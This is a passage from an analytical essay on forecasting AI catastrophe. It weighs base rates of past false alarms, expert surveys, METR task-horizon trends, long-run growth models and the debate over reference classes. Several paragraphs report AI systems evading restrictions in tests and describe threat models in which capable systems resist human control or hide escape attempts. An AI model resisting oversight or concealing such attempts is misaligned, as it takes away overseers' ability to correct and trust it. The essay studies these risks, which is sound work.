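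Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for false positives among 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a needless scare, most of them from four sources. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The full list, later published for the agency in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, divides as follows.

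| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution involved a trade-off with another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The four cases were a decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. In the last case, a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. The government committed $135 million to vaccines and inoculated 40 million people, some of whom died from side effects, but the epidemic never came.

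The 88 cases were all *alleged* false alarms, so the 4 classed as false, or about 5%, don't show how often warnings in general are false. The definition is also narrow. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four because no health agency restricted the vaccine. If we leave out the unsettled and mixed cases, 4 of 32 were false alarms, or 12.5%. If we also count all 11 unregulated scares as false, the share rises to 15 of 43, or 35%, which is probably too high because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

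Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and that such criteria could hide false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify some cases differently. Their study is still a good reason to distrust lists of needless scares, because the supposed scares included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

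The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, 31 health controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed in the 1970s. He checked them a generation later. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they didn't arrive amid other scares, while the amount of hype made no difference. AI warnings are mixed on these markers. Eminent scientists have made them, but the best known reached the public through open letters, interviews and books, when news about AI was already full of alarm.

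Mazur's cases were about products and pollutants that might make some people ill, so the 58% is poor evidence about human extinction. Regulators' alarms also tended to rest on damage that someone had already measured, such as sick asbestos workers or rats with bladder cancer. CFCs were an exception, because Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland inferred the danger from chemistry in 1974, eleven years before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. So a warning that rests on a mechanism alone can be right, though chemists could test the main reactions behind this one in a laboratory.

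### Warnings that people acted on

Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and most of the damage that scientists feared never happened. Such cases make it hard to judge warnings by their outcomes, because the harm doesn't happen whether the warning led people to prevent it or was simply wrong. A successful warning can even hurt the reputation of the person who gave it. Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, remarks in *Book review* (2018) that people who listen to a warning will then play down the risk it helped them avert.

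This count covers eight warnings. It leaves out the older health scares discussed so far and adds the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Two warnings came true: the chain reaction and the arms race. Three were false alarms: the burning atmosphere, recombinant DNA and swine flu. In the other three, the loss of the ozone layer, nuclear winter and Y2K, the worst did not happen, possibly because people acted.

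| Harms that people may have prevented | Record | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as hits | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Counted as misses | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Left out | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The list is hand-picked and another writer would choose differently, but even with the same list, the way the cases are counted changes the rate by a factor of 2.5. Only two of the eight warnings, the burning atmosphere and nuclear winter, raised the possibility of human extinction. If we leave out nuclear winter as untested, the record for extinction is 0 of 1. The Jeffreys formula then gives an estimate of 25%, but it would give the same estimate for any single warning that did not come true, so the figure is not evidence about AI.

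We can sometimes tell a prevented harm from an imaginary one by looking at people who ignored the warning. About 160 million Americans never had the swine flu vaccine, and the epidemic did not reach them, so the vaccine can't be the reason they were spared. Countries that spent little on Y2K had few serious failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than the loudest warnings implied, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired. For ozone, the evidence comes from measuring the chemistry. A warning about the whole world allows no such comparison group. If companies slow down AI development and no catastrophe follows, sceptics can say the warnings were false, and the people who gave them can claim to have prevented it.

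### Clarke and Eddy's test

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy tried to work out in advance which warnings deserve attention. Their 2017 book, *Warnings*, studies experts who foresaw disasters and whom officials ignored, such as Ivor van Heerden, who modelled how a hurricane could flood New Orleans. They call such people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke explained their test to Big Think. It examines four things:

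- **The warner.** Cassandras are recognised experts who rely on data, feel personally responsible for raising the alarm, and have typically never predicted a disaster before.
- **The decision makers.** They often have other plans, can't follow the technical argument, or don't know whose job it is to respond.
- **The issue.** People tend to dismiss a danger that is complex, sounds absurd, has never happened before, or would require enormous changes.
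- **The critics.** It is a bad sign if they reject the warning out of hand without showing what is wrong with the data.

Clarke added in a talk at MIT, reported by MIT News, that genuine Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong.

The test conflates whether a warning is true with why people ignore it. The second and third items mostly explain why people ignore a warning, which has little to do with its truth. An imagined unprecedented disaster would score as well on them as a real danger. Summarizing the book in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke describes several of these factors as determining whether an expert is ignored.

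The first and last items are more relevant to truth, but Clarke and Eddy mainly studied people who turned out to be right. Suppose 80% of true warners are data-driven experts. That trait has a Bayes factor of 2 if 40% of false warners share it, but only 1 if 80% do. We can't estimate the factor without a matching sample of false warners. Bayesian Investor makes the same complaint from experience. He ignores most of the thousands of competent people who warn that some company is in trouble, because their correct warnings look so much like their mistaken ones. He applied the test to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the book's cases, and concluded that it would have given them fairly low priority.

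Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was a Cassandra about AI. He clearly has the sense of personal responsibility, but by then he had been giving the same warning for many years, and he argued more from theory than from data he had collected. Hinton fits the description better, since he spent decades advancing the field before he became known for warning about it.

### How AI warnings compare

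The more convincing past warnings had some combination of a known mechanism, early damage and agreement among specialists. A warning with all three can still be wrong, as the swine flu campaign showed.

AI researchers who warn of catastrophe have a mechanism, which they call instrumental convergence. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable enough system may resist human control whatever its goal is. This argument is reasonable but less exact than the chemistry of ozone depletion, because nobody can calculate how capable a system must be before it tends to resist control, or how strong that tendency will be.

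There is also early evidence for the warnings, since AI systems have evaded restrictions in tests. But they have done nothing close to the harm the warnings describe, and people disagree about what that means. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the public will get used to small escape attempts, and that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. If so, the lack of a major disaster so far is not evidence for or against the warnings.

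Agreement is the weakest of the three. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so people can evidently be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely.

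Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off one that misbehaves. Others expect something more like an agent that will try to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, 35% that we can always turn them off, and 51% that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems. The experts were also split on whether artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, with 42% agreeing that it was. Field notes that rapid progress can make such answers out of date within a few years.

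Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

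This is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that its claims are true, since astrologers would know the terms of astrology better than astronomers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The response rate was 10%, and people with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

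The survey included a small experiment relevant to this explanation. Respondents read one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. But Teller's colleagues only had to check his assumptions about how hot air loses energy, whereas Field's respondents disagree about what kind of thing a future AI will be.

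## Measured trends as the basis for forecasts

Many people who expect powerful AI soon base their forecasts on measurements of AI systems and don't count past predictions as evidence. They argue, reasonably, that a prophet's mistake or a chemist's correct warning has at best an indirect connection to what AI will do in 2028, while the systems of 2028 will come from the same companies and much the same methods as those of 2025 and 2026.

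A base rate is calculated from separate cases, but a forecaster who extrapolates a trend uses earlier points from one process and assumes that the process will continue. Twenty-six AI systems on a rising line show how steep the line has been, but they don't count as 26 independent successes, because if the process changes, all 26 will be misleading in the same direction.

A forecast that assumes a trend will continue also needs an estimate of how likely that is. Suppose we know only that some quantity has grown at least exponentially for seven years. Laplace's formula, with each year as a trial, gives an 8/9 chance that this growth continues for an eighth year and, if it does, a 9/10 chance that it continues for a ninth. The chance of both is 80%. Someone who looked instead at aircraft speeds or the clock rates of computer chips, which rose for decades and then levelled off, would get a different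 figure, so we still have to choose a reference class of past trends to judge how long this one will last.

### Computation, task length and capability indices

The computation used to train the largest AI systems grows about fivefold each year, doubling roughly every five months, according to the website Globaia. Sarma and colleagues think this kind of trend helps predict the future because it follows from the economics of hardware and from investors' decisions. The same economics also limit the trend. If a training run costs $1 billion today and chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, five years of fivefold annual growth would raise the cost of a run to about $580 billion.

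The best-known measure of what AI systems can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. Each AI system attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs.
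4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.

A time horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the best systems' horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the series with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

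The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Globaia puts the best score at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The index has risen in a straight line while the task lengths METR measures have grown exponentially, but the two can describe the same progress because the size of an index point depends on the statistical model behind it. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before comparing the two measures.

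Some writers compare METR's chart to the record of carbon dioxide in the air. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

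The data are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. In its January task set, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that error would shift a forecast date by only about four months. An error that grew with task length would distort forecasts more, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, since METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

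### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The calculation is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

A year's work is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so getting from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI reaches a year's work after 20 months, in July 2028. The date is December 2028 if each doubling takes 4.5 months, and early 2030 if it takes the original seven months.

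Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 in case progress had sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 50 hours. The November figure of about 40 hours is closer to that, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

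A forecast can depend more on the choice of data series than on the doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The table shows when AI would reach a horizon of one working year from each starting point, counting from November 2026.

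| Doubling time | From METR's 40 hours, at 50% success | From OpenAI's 16 minutes, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | September 2030 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | September 2031 |
| 7 months | early 2030 | May 2034 |
| 12 months | July 2032 | autumn 2039 |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the stricter success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a couple of hours on real work, not 16 minutes. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic way to check answers. Much real work has neither, so a forecast about offices or laboratories should give Naam's figures considerable weight.

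The yearly doubling in the last row is also a measured rate. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Their time horizon is about three minutes and has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This trend is useful to someone worried about AI systems that plan without leaving a readable trace, but it would be a poor guide to how soon AI can write large programs.

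The forecaster also has to choose a curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates until it reaches infinity. METR also saw no sign of the slowdown that occurs in an S-shaped curve. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so we can't tell from the data so far where it would level off.

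The choice of curve often matters little in the short run, but two curves that give nearly the same forecast for 2028 can disagree completely about 2030. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. AI then reaches a working year in 16 months, compared with 20 if the doubling time stays constant. But the later doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into 36 months, so the curve reaches infinity in November 2029, which no real system will do.

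### Growth over thousands of years

Data covering all of human history might show whether such accelerations happen. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three modes of growth, each with a roughly constant doubling time, and used the jumps between them to estimate a fourth.

1. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.
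2. Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming.
3. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, it will double output every 9 to 16 days.

Each earlier growth mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over, so Hanson suggested that a new mode might begin within the next century. The fitted model approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years once industry has fully replaced farming, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. With a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to actual experience, the same arithmetic gives a doubling time for the new mode of between three weeks and three months.

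Hanson himself said that the history only weakly suggests a new growth mode, and he is about right. The argument relies on two transitions, and the prehistoric figures are mostly guesses about population. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, so the new mode could not last long. Still, growth has sped up enormously twice, which is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that history rules out a sudden acceleration. Yudkowsky rejects Hanson's estimate because he doubts that we can learn much about AI from earlier growth modes.

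In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman replaced the separate modes with one accelerating curve and random shocks. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, because a larger economy can support more people and more people have more ideas. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. When the model was fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, output reached infinity in 2047 in the median projection. Roodman saw this as a sign that the long-run path of the economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

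The model's main weakness is its account of the last half-century. World growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades before, although the economy is far larger. Richer families have had fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people and, through them, more ideas. Because the model assumes each shock is independent of earlier ones, it treats fifty years of disappointing growth as repeated bad luck instead of a lasting change. AI could restore the link between output and ideas if machines did the work of researchers. But that assumption is a claim about AI capabilities, and the record of farming and steam engines can't support it.

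Karnofsky's argument in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* relies much less on history. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times what it is now. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at this rate must therefore stop within that time, and it began only a few centuries ago. Karnofsky infers that we live in an unusual period, which could end in stagnation, explosive growth or collapse.

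The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact growth rate, since the limit comes after about 16,300 years at 1% growth and about 5,500 years at 3%. Output measures value and not matter, so growth could continue past the limit if people came to value the same atoms more. But they would have to value each atom more than everything the world now produces in a year, which is hard to imagine.

The conclusion about our own century is more limited. If growth has to end in one of the next 82 centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1.2%. It might also end so gradually that no century stands out. Fast growth makes a period unusual, but doesn't by itself make it dangerous. Karnofsky's argument mostly weakens the objection that nobody could live at a special time, because our growth rate is already exceptional under any plausible future. MacAskill's estimate of a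 0.1% to 1% chance that this century is the most influential already allows for this.

### Capability, transformation and catastrophe

The AI series are good evidence that AI systems will become more capable, but weaker evidence about transformation. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's human testers also lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years.

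The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So judgment seems to be improving too, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast.

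Sceptics and worried observers have drawn opposite conclusions from trends over the same years. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that progress was smooth and increasingly expensive, with no sign of AI improving itself. Investment rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so gains had to shrink as models approached that maximum. Epoch AI found that its index, which can keep rising after models master one of its tests, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40% that October. El Louadi was right that nobody had shown sustained self-improvement by 2025, but MMLU was a poor measure of whether progress was slowing.

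The evidence about self-improvement has since changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, it supports a forecast of faster progress, but it also makes simple extrapolation less reliable, because the process that produced the earlier data points is changing.

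Tom Davidson's method of counting failed years deliberately ignored such evidence, but in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) he responds to it. He greatly raises his expectation that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately raises his expectation that this would lead to runaway progress. More research labour has doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, though such a shortage could still appear later.

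None of these curves includes a case in which people permanently lost control of an AI system, so extending them can't show how often that happens. Mowshowitz expects that runaway progress within a year or so would probably kill everyone. METR's figures support the speed of progress in that forecast, but the prediction that everyone would die depends on separate arguments about what goals very capable systems would have and whether anyone could stop them. For someone who already accepts those arguments, a faster trend matters because it leaves less time to prepare.

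### Small impacts and large ones

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often an unrecorded catastrophe happens by counting smaller events of the same kind. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI but accepts them for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe.

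As a rule of thumb, asteroid impacts with ten times the energy are about eight times rarer. Suppose sensors detect four impacts a year with at least the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Impacts a million times as powerful are six tenfold steps up, so they should be about 260,000 times rarer, or roughly one every 65,000 years. Astronomers can check this estimate by dating craters and counting large asteroids through telescopes.

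One could try to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from smaller incidents, as with asteroid impacts. Public databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm, and these could be ranked by severity, from one person harmed to everybody. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year seriously harm at least one person. If incidents ten times as severe are ten times rarer, the chance of one that harms all eight billion people is about 1 in 8 million a year. If they are only about three times rarer, the chance is 1.1% a year, which is about 90,000 times higher. Records of small incidents could narrow this range, but only by assuming that the same pattern holds up to harms billions of times larger, and AI has no equivalent of asteroid craters to check that assumption against.

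Asteroids of every size come from much the same process, at a rate that hardly changes within a human lifetime. AI incidents have many different causes. A chatbot's bad medical advice and a criminal's use of a cloned voice have little in common with a system that resists its operators, so we could not use a million cases of the first two kinds to estimate how often such resistance could become a catastrophe. The number and abilities of AI systems also change every year, and companies fix some of the faults that incidents reveal.

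Researchers could get a narrower, more useful count by recording how often AI systems try to evade human control per thousand comparable tasks, and comparing weaker systems with stronger ones. If the rate rose with capability even after developers tried to reduce it, that would be direct evidence for one step in the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. A falling rate would be reassuring, provided the stronger systems had not become better at hiding their attempts. To turn the rate into a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster would still have to estimate how many attempts would succeed outside a test and how much harm a successful one would do.

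## The view that no past class fits AI

The classes of past prophecies, inventions, expert warnings and trend lines include no case in which people lost control of a machine more capable than themselves. Some writers conclude that looking for the right class is a mistake. They disagree about what to do instead, and some take opposite sides in the debate about AI policy.

The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from a November 2009 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky on taw's post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. He remarked on how many disputes end in this game. He thought this happens because our beliefs come partly from intuition, and when we try to share an intuition, we point to cases that look similar to us, while someone with a different intuition points to other cases. Another commenter gave the example of judging whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals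 are harmless but most carnivorous predators are not. Taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, and proposed "animals bigger than me" as a more worrying class. That class gives the right answer, but taw could pick it because everyone already knows that bears are dangerous.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject three months later in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). By then taw had classed the singularity with failed beliefs in a new world, and Robin Hanson had compared it to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a comparison, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and to the point when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. If a single AI rapidly improved itself and left everyone else behind, he wrote, people would say in hindsight that it had been like the origin of life. If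 the whole economy sped up, they would say it had been like the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would say the fuss had been like the apocalypse of Daniel, the biblical vision of the end times. Being able to name the right class afterwards doesn't help someone who needs a forecast now.

In the comments, Yudkowsky also accused people of searching for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then presenting it as the outside view. When he and Hanson argued about how aliens would treat us, Hanson thought the obvious class was earlier contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead plot how contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

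### Balls from one barrel

Yudkowsky accepts the use of reference classes to predict when a student will finish homework. If the student has always planned to finish ten days early and always finished one day early, Yudkowsky would bet on one day again. He trusts this inference because the many past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to one another, and because much the same forces produced all of them. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* he says that if he had seen how things turned out on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about those instead.

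The condition has a loophole, because a class whose members have little in common can pass it. Farming and industry are so unlike each other that AI may be no further from either than they are from each other. Yudkowsky's other requirements, similar forces and plenty of draws, are what rule out Hanson's growth modes. Failed prophecies have the draws but not the forces, since nothing that made a sect miscalculate the Last Judgment affects whether a machine escapes control. (It may well affect whether people believe that one will.)

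The condition is also a strict one, meant for deciding when we can stop gathering evidence and rely on the base rate alone. In 2010, Yudkowsky mainly objected to people who cited the planning experiments as a reason not to examine arguments about AI at all. Hanson protested that he had spent more time than most on those arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. A class that fails the condition could still supply a starting estimate, as long as nobody treats that estimate as final.

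### Weak predictions from causes

Yudkowsky (2008) set out his alternative in *The Weak Inside View*, before he made his complaint. He distinguished three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the first Moon rocket's path before launch because they understand each part precisely. People planning an ordinary project should rely on the record of similar projects, because nobody can foresee all the delays. But when the underlying causes change, he thinks the record fails too. In his view, the best anyone can do then is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions about the direction of change, and only when the support is heavily on one side.

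He illustrated this with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

1. Human engineers' thinking is one of the main causes of the trend.
2. All the data come from a period when those engineers' brains ran at the same speed.
3. Suppose that better-designed minds, running a million times faster, took over the work.
4. Progress should then be faster than the trend implies.

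He declined to say how much faster, or whether the curve would still be exponential. He would not have bet against someone who extended the line from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would be doing the work throughout. By the same reasoning, forecasts based on METR's task lengths become less reliable as AI does more of the research.

Even the conclusion about direction is less certain than it looks. Chip designers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, yet the doubling time did not keep shrinking, because each generation was also harder to design. Whether faster thinking speeds up progress therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder. A million-fold increase in thinking speed would probably outpace the growing difficulty. But an argument for catastrophe also has to establish other steps, including what goals the machines would have and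 whether anyone could stop them, and the evidence must strongly favor one side at every step.

Hanson answered Yudkowsky the next day by listing ways to think about a hammer. Comparing it to a mask with the same texture and colours helps someone choosing wall decorations but not someone packing a toolbox. So whether two things are similar depends on the purpose, and Hanson thought economists' concepts for innovation and growth suited the question of AI. He said economists had tried these concepts on many events, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others used. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

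Yudkowsky would have liked to know how the two approaches had fared when they clashed in the past, but he conceded that he could not think of a case. He offered the first molecule that copied itself as an example of a break that no one could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier trends, though he didn't claim that he would have foreseen its consequences either.

### One name for many methods

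Some of this dispute is about what the term “outside view” means. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, studied the research on good forecasters and began urging people to take the outside view more often. He then noticed that people, himself included, were using the term for many different things. Kokotajlo (2021) listed these uses from memory in *Taboo “Outside View”*. The table shows most of his list, with examples close to his.

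| What people call the outside view | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Tom Davidson's four classes of past technologies and discoveries |
| Extrapolating a trend | Dating AGI from the growth of world output |
| Correcting for bias | Adding years to a forecast because one's friends are excited about AI |
| Deferring to many people | Adopting the result of an expert survey |
| Averaging several methods | Weighting each forecast by intuition |
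| Distrusting weird claims | Noticing that AI risk sounds like science fiction |

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI might arrive was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

The planning experiments don't support adding a few years by feel, or dismissing a claim because it sounds odd. But someone who does either and then says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" implies that the experiments support their method. Kokotajlo therefore proposed that people drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method, for example by saying that they are deferring to the markets, or that the idea strikes them as weird. He likes reference classes and thinks every method on his lists has its uses. But he rejects the idea that people must use the outside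 view because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would need a record of past take-offs to work.

A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought a permanent ban on the term "outside view" was excessive, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and that we can simply ask them what they mean. Another reader kept using both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. Either proposal would improve the debate about AI, where people often use "outside view" for both a count of failed prophecies and a feeling that the subject is silly.

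### No class, no theory, no record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, apply the objection to policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction from AI.

Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect. But if a car insurer switches to another reasonable data set, its risk estimate might change by about 20%, which the business can tolerate.

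A probability can come from a theory of the situation instead of from past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The closest equivalent for AI is estimates of how much computation would match a human brain, but these rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

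If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because the skill is unlikely to carry over. It is also very hard to tell from a forecaster's scores whether they overestimate rare events.

Without any of these, they say, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions, but they do object to governments relying on them, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would impose a definite loss on some people to prevent a speculative harm. Because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they examine at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside why forecasters might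 underestimate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor thus agree with Yudkowsky that AI is unlike anything on record and that base rates borrowed from past cases mislead. But they conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, while Yudkowsky concludes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, that nobody should build superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what can replace the missing statistics. He accepts an argument about causes if it favors one side strongly enough, even if it yields no precise figure. Narayanan and Kapoor want a theory that both sides can rely on before a government acts on it. Yudkowsky also puts the burden of proof on the people building a new kind of mind, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the people restricting others. The lack of a reference class doesn't support either position on the burden of proof.

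This view also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue the point in a later essay, but that argument too would have to be about causes.

### Whether a poor class beats none

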